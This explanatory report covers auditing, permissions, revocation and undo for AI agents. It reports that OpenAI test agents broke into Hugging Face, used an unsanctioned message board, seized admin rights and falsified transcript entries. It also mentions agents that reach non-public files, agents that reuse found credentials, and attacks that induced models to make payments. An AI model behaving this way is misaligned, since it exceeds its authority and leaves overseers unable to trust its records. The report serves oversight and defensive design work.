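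The supplier needs to keep the rest of its training data to have a good chance of removing the influence of one part from the model. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves that a method which receives only the data to be deleted can't always work out what retraining without that data would have produced, unless the model has memorised enough about the remaining data. Keeping the remaining data conflicts with the aim of holding personal data no longer than necessary.

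The benefits office can avoid much of this trouble by keeping facts that change, such as rent limits, out of the training data and letting the agent retrieve them. Staff can then correct a faulty table by replacing a file. If the supplier fine-tunes a model on past decisions, it should keep the original model and record which rent table each decision used. It can then repeat the fine-tuning without the decisions that used a faulty table, which costs far less than training a large model from scratch.

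The supplier could also run the retrained model on the 1,200 old claims and look for decisions that change. But some decisions would change even between two models trained on the same data, because training involves chance. Gulati and Wunder measure this variation by retraining on the full data with new random settings. If 60 decisions change after the deletion and 45 change between two models trained on the same data, the faulty decisions probably account for only about 15 of the 60. Nobody could tell which 15, so a caseworker would have to review all 60 by hand before the office could repay anyone.

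## Audits: from records to a verdict

By June the benefits office may have sound logs, a second record that it doesn't control and provenance for every payment. Someone still has to use them to work out whether the office did what it promised. An auditor starts with a claim, such as "the agent refuses a renewal only when the claimant's normal wage is above the limit", and a standard to test it against, here the income rule. She lists the records that could settle the claim and finds out who writes each one. Before she reads any of them, she and the office agree on a decision rule for what evidence will count for or against the claim, because an office that has already seen the results can choose a rule that it passes. Then she reads the records and gives a verdict, and somebody has to act on it.

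### Claims that records can settle

Many claims about AI agents cannot be audited as stated. Zhao calls a claim auditable only if someone has specified the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to test the claim and who writes them, and the decision rule. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The idea comes from accounting, where practitioners check that they have suitable criteria and can get the evidence before they accept a job.

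An auditor can then reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that any action broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm states that a person approves every external email, but gives no policy, period or records. Zhao turns this statement into an auditable claim: every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each email must be covered by a grant from the firm's authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in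 person must approve it before the agent sends the email.

The agent writes its own log, the authorisation server logs the permissions granted, and a mail gateway logs every delivery. Four emails show how an auditor can combine these records.

| Email | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First | All three logs match, and a person approved the grant beforehand | This email complied |
| Second | An employee confirmed it in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log contains no grant | Violation, so the claim is contradicted |
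| Third | The agent's log names no grant, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
| Fourth | The gateway delivered it from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log doesn't include it | Undecidable, because a person may have used the same account |

Judging the second email requires distinguishing a click from a grant. The click shows only that the chat software recorded a confirmation under an employee's account. She may have answered a vague question, such as whether to send the file, and the agent's own software wrote the only record of her answer. A grant specifies the recipient and the exact file in advance, in a system the agent doesn't control. If the agent then attached a different file, its hash would not match the one in the grant. Similarly, a caseworker who clicks "OK" when the benefits agent offers to process the day's renewals has not approved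 setting a particular claimant's payment to zero.

Even a grant can't show that the person understood what she approved, and the verdict does not settle who is legally liable. The rewritten claim is also narrower than the firm's original statement because it leaves out emails without attachments. An auditor could support the narrower claim even if the firm is wrong to say that a person approves every external email, so the auditor should publish both versions. Zhao invented the case as a teaching example and has not tested the method on a working agent.

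### Why a clean sample can't support "every"

The second email contradicts the claim no matter how many others complied. But the auditor needs the server's log to be complete for the period when someone could have approved the grant. Otherwise the grant might have been recorded in the part the firm lost, as with the third email.

Supporting the claim takes much more evidence, because the agent's log can't show an email that the agent left out. Zhao proves that a rule based only on such a log can never return "supported" if it never gives a wrong verdict. To reach that verdict, the auditor would have to match every March delivery in the gateway's log to a grant.

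Zhao's proof about contradiction assumes that the agent and its operators may omit actions but never invent them. That assumption is unsafe, because Dai and colleagues got a real harness to log events that never happened. Before accusing anyone on the basis of an agent's own log, an auditor should check that the action also appears in a record the agent didn't write.

An auditor who can't read every case has to take a sample, a subject Zhao sets aside. If a fraction p of the cases is faulty, the chance that n random cases all turn out clean is

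(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of cases are faulty, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains no faulty cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If an office had made 500 faulty decisions out of 50,000, about one such audit in twenty would find nothing wrong. After a clean sample of 300, the auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 1 per cent of decisions are faulty. That may be good enough for the office's managers, but it doesn't support a claim about every decision.

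The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault she sees. If she recognises only half, the chance of a clean result rises from 5 to 22 per cent.

Rare faults are much harder to catch. If the arrears mistake affected forty of the year's 50,000 decisions, a random sample of 300 would have a 79 per cent chance of missing them all. The auditor would need to sample about 3,600 cases for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If provenance records let her pick out the 600 refused renewals in which the payslip included a one-off payment, and all forty mistakes were among them, a random sample of 50 of those would give her about a 97 per cent chance. She would still need a general sample to estimate how often the agent goes wrong elsewhere.

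### Records from before the first decision

The agent could follow its income rule perfectly even if the rule was wrong for people with irregular pay. An auditor who read only the agent's logs would find nothing to report. The reviewability framework of Cobbe and colleagues extends the records back to the original decision to have the system. It divides the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation.

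When the office commissions a system, it should record what the system is for, why the office needs it and which process it will replace. Minutes of board meetings and consultants' reports may be relevant. If the office assessed the system's likely effects, it should keep the assessment, the name of whoever carried it out and a note of what changed as a result. It should also keep the tender, the contract and the tests the product had to pass before acceptance. The contract needs to let the office audit the supplier or compel it to provide information. Such a term might have helped in the Australian rent subsidy case.

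The framework draws on English administrative law, in which courts generally examine how an official reached a decision, including whether she considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, rather than whether the decision was right. A reviewer can often check this without understanding how a model works internally, by looking at the factors its designers chose, the data they trained it on and the data it received in a particular case. In the March refusal, the reviewer could check whether anyone who specified the agent had thought about arrears. If the office's specification defined the monthly wage as the total on the payslip, the supplier built what the office ordered.

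Partial records can lead an audit to blame the wrong thing. An office that keeps every model output but no record of its own meetings will tend to find its faults in the model. Cobbe and colleagues ask for records that are accurate, proportionate, relevant to the account someone will have to give, and understandable to the people who will receive them. They leave each institution to decide what these criteria mean in practice, so an office could follow the framework and still record too little.

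### Measuring whether an agent can be audited

Nian and colleagues try to put numbers on the question. Each of their five dimensions of auditability has two measurements.

| Dimension | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the required fields that survive for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of phases observed, such as retries and approvals; amount of activity missing |
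| Policy checkability | Share of policies that the record can settle; time from a violation to its discovery |
| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a full chain of responsibility; average length of chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Level of protection, from none through append-only and hash-chained to signed; time needed to verify it |

A log can score well on one measure and badly on another. A log that records only "payment updated" for each change covers every action but few of the required fields. Or suppose an agent drafts an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites it and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the final version, an auditor can't tell whether the agent got approval or bypassed the check.

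If a log omits a single field, auditors may be unable to determine whether any policy that depends on that field was followed. For example, if no entry records who approved a payment, an auditor can't tell from the log whether the office followed its approval rule, however many entries there are.

The office has to choose its own pass marks, so two very different systems could both count as auditable. It could start with a test from Infosecurity Magazine that takes less work. Staff pick one consequential action that an agent took last week and, using only existing records, try to establish who the agent was, what it was allowed to do, why the system permitted the action, what influenced it and what happened.

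Nian and colleagues support their case with 617 security weaknesses that a scanning program found in six open-source agent projects, 269 of them critical. They treat security as a precondition for auditability and accept that the weaknesses don't measure auditability directly. The count doesn't measure how much of the agents' activity an auditor could reconstruct.

Their measurements of delay and wrongly blocked calls are more useful. A gate that checks each tool call before the agent carries it out, and signs a record of it, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so nobody would notice the delay. The gate blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set but also stopped 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. If the benefits agent made one payment change for each of 50,000 claims a year, the same rate would hold up 600 of them.

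They also tested a way to work out which agent wrote what after the logs have gone, using statistical signals hidden in the agents' text from the start. In ordinary tests, it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text to the right agent. In a harder test with every agent's identifiers removed, accuracy was 21 to 24 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for the best rival method. An auditor could use this to narrow down who wrote a harmful passage, but not to decide whether anyone had broken a policy.

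### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the two reports published on 26 August, one by OpenAI and a longer one by the outside researchers. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI.

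They worked mainly from two sets of records. One was a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had used without permission. The other was about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote down.

On their first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. An auditor can't use such a selection to estimate how many agents took part, because it favours the ones that did. After the researchers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI used a simpler rule, searching two models' transcripts from the main week for any mention of the board, and provided 1,196 transcripts.

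To test whether this set was complete, the researchers drew 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. Financial auditors do much the same when they trace outside confirmations into a company's books. The researchers concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90 per cent of it, because most were missing small pieces. Agents also exchanged some messages elsewhere, which the test could not count.

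From these records, the researchers established that about 1,200 agents had used the board, about 700 had joined the attack, and two models accounted for nearly all the agents. They also put the main events in order. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI first said the agents were trying to steal the solutions to a test. The researchers concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the software that scored them worked. This conclusion is less certain than the agent counts because it depends partly on the agents' written reasoning.

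The researchers were less sure that the records were genuine. Over 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The researchers found only small falsifications that were easy to spot, but could not rule out ones that were harder to spot. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board to any important degree, but could not rule it out. The agents under investigation had written these records, and only some of the records could be compared with anything else.

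The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read most of them. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. When reading the transcripts, GPT-5.6 Sol overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also described one plainly deceptive act without making clear that the act was deceptive. The researchers found no sign that the model had lied to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

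OpenAI set the dates for the investigation and agreed on seven questions with the researchers. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned repairs would be enough. The public has to rely largely on OpenAI on these three issues, which matter most for preventing another incident. OpenAI's own report did contain some damaging facts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation.

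OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers kept the right to state whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and wrote that it had not, except where the report noted it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in and that this had affected some of their drafting choices, but they stood by their conclusions.

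A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. This is a fair standard for the next serious incident. But even with six days and limited rights, three outsiders corrected the apparent motive and exposed the gaps in the first set of transcripts. The public would have learned much less from a company report alone.

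### Compulsory and voluntary audits

Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Under SB 315, they must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the comparable laws in California and New York require no independent audit. The Illinois requirement covers companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

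The law gives these auditors better access than the Hugging Face researchers had. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, explains that a developer must give them everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. The developer must also publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report, so it can't keep an unfavourable verdict entirely secret. The public sees only a redacted version of the full report.

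The auditor's independence is less secure. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who presumably wants to be rehired and so has an incentive to be lenient. A regulator could weaken this incentive by assigning auditors itself, or by limiting how many years in a row one firm may audit the same developer.

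Developers also partly set the standard for their own audits. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes an audit of "substantial compliance", and DLA Piper (2026) ties it to the part of the law on safety frameworks, which developers write themselves. If a developer promises only to "take appropriate precautions", an auditor will struggle to show that it failed to do so. Zhao's four requirements would help by making the developer name the version, period, records and decision rule for each promise. "Substantial" compliance also allows for some failures, so a favourable report would not mean that the developer had kept every promise.

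California has instead built a market for audits through two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed together. According to CIO Dive's summary, SB 813 lets independent organisations assess AI systems against state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. Senator McNerney's office, which sponsored SB 813, calls its framework voluntary. Developers can use it to prove their good conduct, but careless ones need not take part. The register may matter more, since buyers such as a city benefits office could require a registered auditor in their contracts.

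In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that six technology companies had signed a voluntary White House accord that includes an external auditor. Evaluators inside a company could see problems as they develop, whereas the Hugging Face researchers arrived more than two weeks after the attack. But the evaluators' access would depend on the company's goodwill unless the promise becomes a contract or a law.

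### Audits that change nothing

New York City has already tried compulsory AI audits on a smaller scale through Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. The law covers employers that rely heavily on software to choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must test the software for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the software.

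Few employers appear to have done so. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. An employer decides for itself whether its software has enough influence on hiring to fall under the law, and it doesn't have to publish that decision, so an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation or an exemption. In Zhao's terms, compliance is undecidable, because there is no statement from each employer about what software it uses and how.

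The city was also poorly placed to find out. It could impose fines but rarely found violations to penalize. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software never reached the department. When the department examined 32 companies, it found one possible violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

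Even a published audit may have no effect, because Local Law 144 does not require an employer to stop using software that the audit shows is biased. Candidates can read the figures and sue under other laws, if they know which software rejected them. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, so the developer may worry more about the published summary than the fine.

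Speed matters as much as severity. Infosecurity Magazine compares two other incidents. When an agent misbehaved during a test at the UK's AI Security Institute, monitoring detected unusual data leaving the system and staff contained the problem within an hour. An OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, but Services Australia, the affected agency, did not hear about it until 10 September. After twelve weeks, even a perfect reconstruction could not help anyone who had needed to act in June.

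The benefits office can set the consequences of each verdict when it agrees on the decision rule. If the auditor contradicts the claim about refusals, the office could require a named manager to suspend refusals within a day and reopen every similar case. The office also needs a rule for undecidable verdicts. If they have no consequences, the office is better off losing a log than keeping one that shows a violation. It could pay the claimant whenever its own missing record is the only reason nobody can tell whether the refusal was right.

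## Permissions that can be narrowed and withdrawn one by one

A manager who has a day to suspend an agent's refusals can do so without stopping anyone's rent payments only if the agent has separate permissions for refusing and paying. If the agent logs in to the payment system with one password for everything, she can only suspend both together.

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of principles for protecting information in computers. One, least privilege, gives every program and user only the permissions the job requires, which limits the harm a faulty agent can do. Another, separation of privilege, requires two independent keys for a sensitive action, like a bank deposit box that needs both the customer's key and the bank's. This prevents a single fault from causing the most serious harm.

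AI agents make least privilege harder to apply. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent designs, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that an agent can often choose between plans that need different permissions. The benefits agent might read a payslip on the office's own machine or send it to an outside service. Sending it requires permission to disclose the payslip as well as to read it, so the office must decide which plans are acceptable before it can set the minimum permissions.

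### Access lists, capabilities and the confused deputy

An access list belongs to an object and names everyone who may use it. A capability is an unforgeable token that carries a permission, like a key. The office can read an access list to see who may change payments, and can remove a name at once. Capabilities make it easier to pass on a narrower permission, but the office may not know who has copies.

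In 1988, Norm Hardy described the classic problem with access lists. A company let its customers run a compiler, a program that translates code, and choose a file for its output. The compiler could also write to a protected folder, because it kept usage statistics there. A customer chose the company's billing file, in the same folder, as her output file, and the compiler overwrote it. She had no right to change that file, but the system checked only the compiler's rights. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. With capabilities, the customer would have had to give the compiler a token for the output file, and she had none for the billing file.

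The benefits agent is a deputy too. An access list would not stop a payment based on the forged landlord's letter about a new account, because the list records only that the agent may make payments. A capability to pay any account would not stop it either, because the agent could believe the letter and use the capability. The office needs a narrower capability for each tenancy, valid only for the landlord's verified account. Then neither the forger nor the agent has a capability that covers the new account.

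### Four grants for one agent

The office can divide the work into reading, drafting, requesting and paying, and give each grant a holder, object, action, limit, expiry and issuer.

| Grant | Holder | Object | Action | Limit | Expiry | Issuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Benefits agent | Claims in today's queue | Open documents | 250 claims | End of the day | Claims manager |
| Drafting | Benefits agent | Letters on those claims | Write drafts | No sending | End of the day | Claims manager |
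| Requesting | Benefits agent | Payments on those claims | Propose a change | 50 changes a day | One hour | Claims manager |
| Paying | Payment service | Verified landlord accounts | Pay agreed requests | 20 an hour, €200 each | 15 minutes | City treasurer |

The claims manager should again split the permission to make requests, so that requests to refuse or reduce a payment need a separate permission. She could then withdraw only that permission while caseworkers decided the refusals.

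A payment is meant to require both the agent's request and an independent check by the payment service. If the service pays whatever the agent requests, the agent in effect controls both steps. The service has to check each request against something the agent didn't write, such as the list of verified accounts.

In Mandato, the signed-permission design by Racioppi, each grant also has a supervision setting. A permitted call can run automatically or wait for a person to confirm it, and the system can forbid a call but still log the attempt. No AI model takes part in deciding whether to allow a call. The conditions are deliberately simple, such as a range of amounts or a list of permitted values, so that the system can show a one-line explanation of each check.

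### Passing on less than one holds

The benefits agent may give part of its work to another agent. Under *attenuation*, the permission it passes on may not exceed its own in scope, amount or duration. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, calls this the governing principle of delegation.

Under Racioppi's test, the derived grant may cover only tools and values that the parent covers. It must keep every condition of the parent, including any requirement for a person's confirmation, and its period must fall inside the parent's. Suppose the benefits agent may request payments of up to €200 until 17:00. It can let a second agent request up to €150 until 16:00, but not until 18:00, because a smaller amount can't make up for a longer period.

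Checking each derived grant against its parent is not enough when a limit applies to a total. If an agent with a limit of 20 payments an hour gives three others a limit of 20 each, every derived grant passes the check, but together they allow 60. The office needs one counter that all of them share, or a rule that the derived limits add up to no more than 20. Racioppi lists how such quotas interact with delegation as an open design question.

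OAuth, today's most common system for delegated access, makes it awkward to narrow permissions when passing them on. It is behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. When the user agrees, an authorisation server gives the app a token that states what the app may do and for how long. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a protocol for agent identity, notes that only the server can narrow an OAuth token, so an agent has to go back to the server before delegating. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds that OAuth was not designed to efficiently handle agents delegating to other agents.

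The holder of a macaroon, a kind of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, can narrow its permissions. Each token ends in a code computed from a secret key and the token's conditions. To add a condition, such as "only until 16:00", the holder computes a new code from the old one and the condition, then passes on the new code but not the old one. The recipient can add more conditions in the same way but can't work backwards to remove one. But any service that checks a macaroon needs the secret key, which would also let it create tokens. *AIP* therefore recommends macaroons only for simple cases within one organisation, where everyone trusts the services that check them.

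### What happens after a withdrawal

Suppose that at 10:00 the manager revokes the agent's permission to request reductions. The agent has already passed part of this permission to a second agent. Both agents' tokens last 15 minutes, and the server issued the latest one at 9:58.

| Part of the system | After 10:00 |
|---|---|
| Authorisation server | Issues no new tokens under this grant or any grant derived from it |
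| Payment service, which asks the server about every token | Refuses the next request |
| Letter service, which checks each token's signature itself | Accepts the latest token until 10:13 |
| Branch office that has lost its connection | Accepts old tokens until they expire, unless it has a rule for stopping sooner |
| Reductions already in the payment queue | Take effect unless someone cancels them |

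The payment service and the letter service show the usual trade-off. A service that checks tokens itself is faster than one that asks the server, and it keeps working if the server fails, but it may accept a token that has been revoked. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft of good practice for the internet's main standards body, allows both methods. It suggests that the server could notify services that check tokens themselves when a token is revoked, and they must then stop using the old token and any stored decisions based on it.

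A branch office without a connection doesn't receive the revocation notice. Racioppi proposes that it refuse every request once its list of revocations is older than a set limit. With a five-minute limit, the branch would stop accepting the revoked grant by 10:05, but it would also stop every legitimate payment whenever the network failed for more than five minutes. The office could apply this rule to reductions and let staff keep reading claims with an older list.

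Revoking a permission should normally also withdraw the permissions derived from it, but an agent may have permission from more than one source. According to Zhou and Zhang, a design called VERA cuts only the revoked link and keeps an agent's access as long as at least one independent chain of permission remains. If the benefits office and the parks department shared a letter-writing agent and the benefits office withdrew its permission, the agent could still work for the parks department. The payment system would still have to check which department each request came from, or the agent could use its remaining permission to continue the benefits office's work.

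Queued reductions are harder, because the agent made the request while it still had permission. Zhou and Zhang also mention retries, in which software repeats a request because it never received confirmation that the original succeeded. The payment service can catch both by checking the grant again just before it changes a payment. Revoking permissions in systems like these is still a research topic, and is the subject of *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) and *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026).

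### How much an agent can spend before its token expires

If revocation fails altogether, the token's expiry still limits the damage. The most that anyone can pay out with one token is

payments per hour × largest payment × hours until expiry

At 20 payments an hour of at most €200 each, a 15-minute token can cost the office up to €1,000 and a 24-hour token up to €96,000.

The €1,000 figure holds only if the system spreads the limit evenly, allowing no more than five payments in any quarter of an hour. Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, counts calls in fixed periods instead. If each period is an hour, a thief who steals a token issued at 10:50 could make 20 payments before 11:00 and another 20 just afterwards, taking €8,000. A 24-hour token can overlap 25 such periods, so a thief could take €100,000.

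The bound is also per token, so if the agent's software renews its token automatically and nobody notices a fault for a day, the loss can reach €96,000 even with 15-minute tokens. A short lifetime only determines how quickly a decision to stop takes effect. It also makes the office more dependent on the authorisation server, which has to issue 96 tokens a day instead of one, and payments stop within 15 minutes if the server fails.

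A limit in euros would not have prevented the March refusal, because the agent set the payment to zero. The office needs a separate limit on refusals. If the agent's permission had stopped after ten income-based refusals until a caseworker checked them, the arrears mistake could have affected at most ten families before the check.

### Proposals, prototypes and systems in use

Kodathala tested whether an office could rely on the model to refuse improper requests. The test subjected fifteen models to attacks based on real incidents, such as a stranger claiming the owner's authority. Kodathala ran each attack five times and counted it as refused only if the model never attempted the dangerous action. The 14 models that completed all eight attacks refused between 38 and 100 per cent of them, and the most expensive model refused only half.

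With aiAuthZ in place, no dangerous call got through, and each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds. Kodathala acknowledges that this is unsurprising, since the policy denied strangers the tools that the attacks needed. A comparison on nine reconstructed incidents is more informative. The full gateway, which checks both who sent the user's message and the details of each call, blocked all nine. A version that checked only the details blocked four. In the other five, the attacker used a tool that the owner also needed, so a rule that ignored who was asking had to block both or allow both. A version that relied only on delegation tokens blocked none. Kodathala built these reduced versions to compare parts of the design, so the scores don't measure rival products.

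Strict limits can block legitimate work. In a banking test, the gateway allowed payments only to known recipients and blocked all seven calls that attackers had induced two models to make. But it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100 to 80 per cent. No attack succeeded even without the gateway, so the restriction reduced useful work without preventing any loss. A benefits office regularly pays new landlords, so with such a limit it would need a quick way to verify them.

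Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including Amazon, OpenAI and Okta, mostly combine existing standards. They want every agent to have its own identity and short-lived credentials, which must never reach the language model. They reject permanent keys, which are hard to replace and don't show who is using them. For a single payment, they suggest a transaction token tied to the payment's details, so that a thief who found the token in a log couldn't use it to pay a larger amount. An approval also has to be tied to the details of the action it approves, as in the email audit.

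The draft is still a proposal. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force adopted Kasselman and colleagues' text and replaced it with its own version. Zhao points out that even a "must" in such a draft creates no legal duty. But OAuth is already in wide use, and so is SPIFFE, a system that gives each running program its own short-lived credentials.

In September 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026) followed in October with ten principles for agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles include minimal, temporary and revocable access, and a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try. NIST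 accepts that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten, and it has yet to publish its practical guide.

| Design | Status in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth and SPIFFE | In wide use | Long experience with ordinary software, less with chains of agents |
| aiAuthZ | Working research software | Tests by its developer |
| Mandato | Under construction | Targets, but no results |
| Internet Engineering Task Force draft | Proposal | None of its own |
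| NIST principles | Guidance | Demonstrations planned |

### Harmless permissions that combine into harm

The benefits agent may have permission to read a claimant's medical papers and to write to her landlord. If it quotes those papers in a letter to the landlord, it discloses her illness without exceeding either permission. Kodathala admits that a gateway that checks one call at a time can't prevent this.

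Nobody can review every combination of permissions, since just twenty permissions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Some designs in Zhou and Zhang's survey attach labels to data so that the system can stop medical details from reaching a landlord by any route. Another, Bounded Agents, records what an agent has done in a session and rejects prohibited combinations. Someone still has to list those combinations, and the system must decide on requests one at a time, because two requests that arrive together could otherwise both pass before either is recorded.

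The office could begin with the few combinations that would do the most harm. It could require a caseworker to read any outgoing letter the agent writes after opening medical papers. If 5 per cent of 200 daily claims include such papers, she would read about ten letters a day. The office could also block payments to a recently changed bank account until someone has phoned the landlord.

### Borrowed passwords and forgotten grants

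Separate permissions are useless if the agent can act through an employee's account. *AI Identity* warns that unmodified OAuth pushes developers either to let the agent reuse a person's token or to give it a broad permanent key. If the agent uses a caseworker's login, it can do everything she can, and the payment system records its actions as hers. The manager can't withdraw the agent's access without also locking out the caseworker.

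Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo (2026) criticise this practice in *Back to the Future*, a post on NIST's blog. According to the Japanese technology site @IT, they also warn that an agent may find credentials left behind in a system and use them to widen its own access.

One remedy is to keep the passwords in a vault outside the agent's reach. The agent refers to a password by a label, and the vault uses the password only for permitted calls. Access can then be revoked by cancelling the label, and a thief who steals the label can't use it elsewhere. But the vault becomes a valuable target, and if it fails, so does every service that depends on it. The agent's permissions must also be limited by the authority of the person it acts for. *Overlaying Governance* notes that an OAuth token limits what an application may do for a user without defining what the user may do. If a caseworker can approve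 only €500, her agent shouldn't be able to approve €1,000 just because its token allows it.

Permissions also accumulate, because staff notice at once when an agent lacks one it needs, but keeping an unused one causes no immediate problem. If the office starts with ten permissions and adds two a month without removing any, it will have 34 after a year, and the number of pairs of permissions will have grown from 45 to 561. An audit of the agent's actions won't reveal the unused ones. Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend that evaluations also cover the unauthorised effects an agent could still cause. Provided staff have time for scheduled reviews, they can compare the list of grants with three months of logs and let unused permissions expire, except those needed for rare tasks such as the annual rent increase.

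### Rules too fine to maintain

An office that applies least privilege as finely as possible can end up with rules that nobody understands. Forty types of document, four actions and twelve districts give 1,920 possible rules. Reviewing them all once a year, at ten minutes each, would take 320 hours. Staff are more likely to skip a review that long, and when a forgotten rule blocks an urgent payment, someone will probably give the agent a broad exception to get the work done.

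Software can write some of the rules. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that use a task's description or the agent's plan to work out which permissions the task needs. This saves work, but if a model makes the selection, it can choose too many permissions or too few. The office should therefore set an outer limit by hand, and attenuation then prevents any automatic choice from exceeding it. Asking a person about every doubtful call can't replace this limit, because people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them.

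The manager can decide how finely to divide permissions by asking which ones she might need to withdraw while keeping the others. One grant can cover reading both payslips and tenancy agreements, because she would never withdraw one and keep the other. She may well need to stop the agent from issuing refusals while letting it continue to make payments, so it is worth keeping those permissions separate even if she uses the separation only once.

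## Undoing what an AI agent has done

When the manager withdraws the benefits agent's power to refuse claims, the refusals it has already made still stand. She can use provenance records to list the affected families, but someone has to repair each case. Restoration will work for a few families, but most will need compensation.

### When exact restoration is possible

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have saved the earlier state in full. Whoever restores it must already have the authority to write it back without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it.

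Suppose the claimant received €180 towards her rent on the first of each month, until the agent set the payment to zero at 02:10 on 14 March. Five minutes later, exact restoration was still possible because the payment system had stored the old amount, the agent could change payments, and the refusal letter was still in the print queue. By June, the system still had the old amount, but the claimant had read the letter and had not received three payments, so the office could no longer meet the third condition.

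Stopping an agent can make its actions harder to undo. A manager who revokes an agent's permission to change payments also stops it from restoring them, so caseworkers need their own way to reverse its changes.

### Snapshots and version histories

A snapshot is a complete copy of some data at one moment. If the office copies its payment records every midnight, it can restore them to how they were before the refusal. Restoring that copy early on 14 March would do little damage, but doing so in June would erase three months of everyone else's work. A version history keeps every old value of each record, so a caseworker can restore one claimant's record and leave the others alone. But if a colleague entered the claimant's new rent in May, restoring the whole record to its March version would erase the new rent.

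Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file after a colleague had changed a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the colleague's work in all four versions of this test. Another program restored a file only if nobody had changed it since the agent did, so it left both the colleague's work and the agent's mistake in place. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When the colleague had changed the same line as the agent, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

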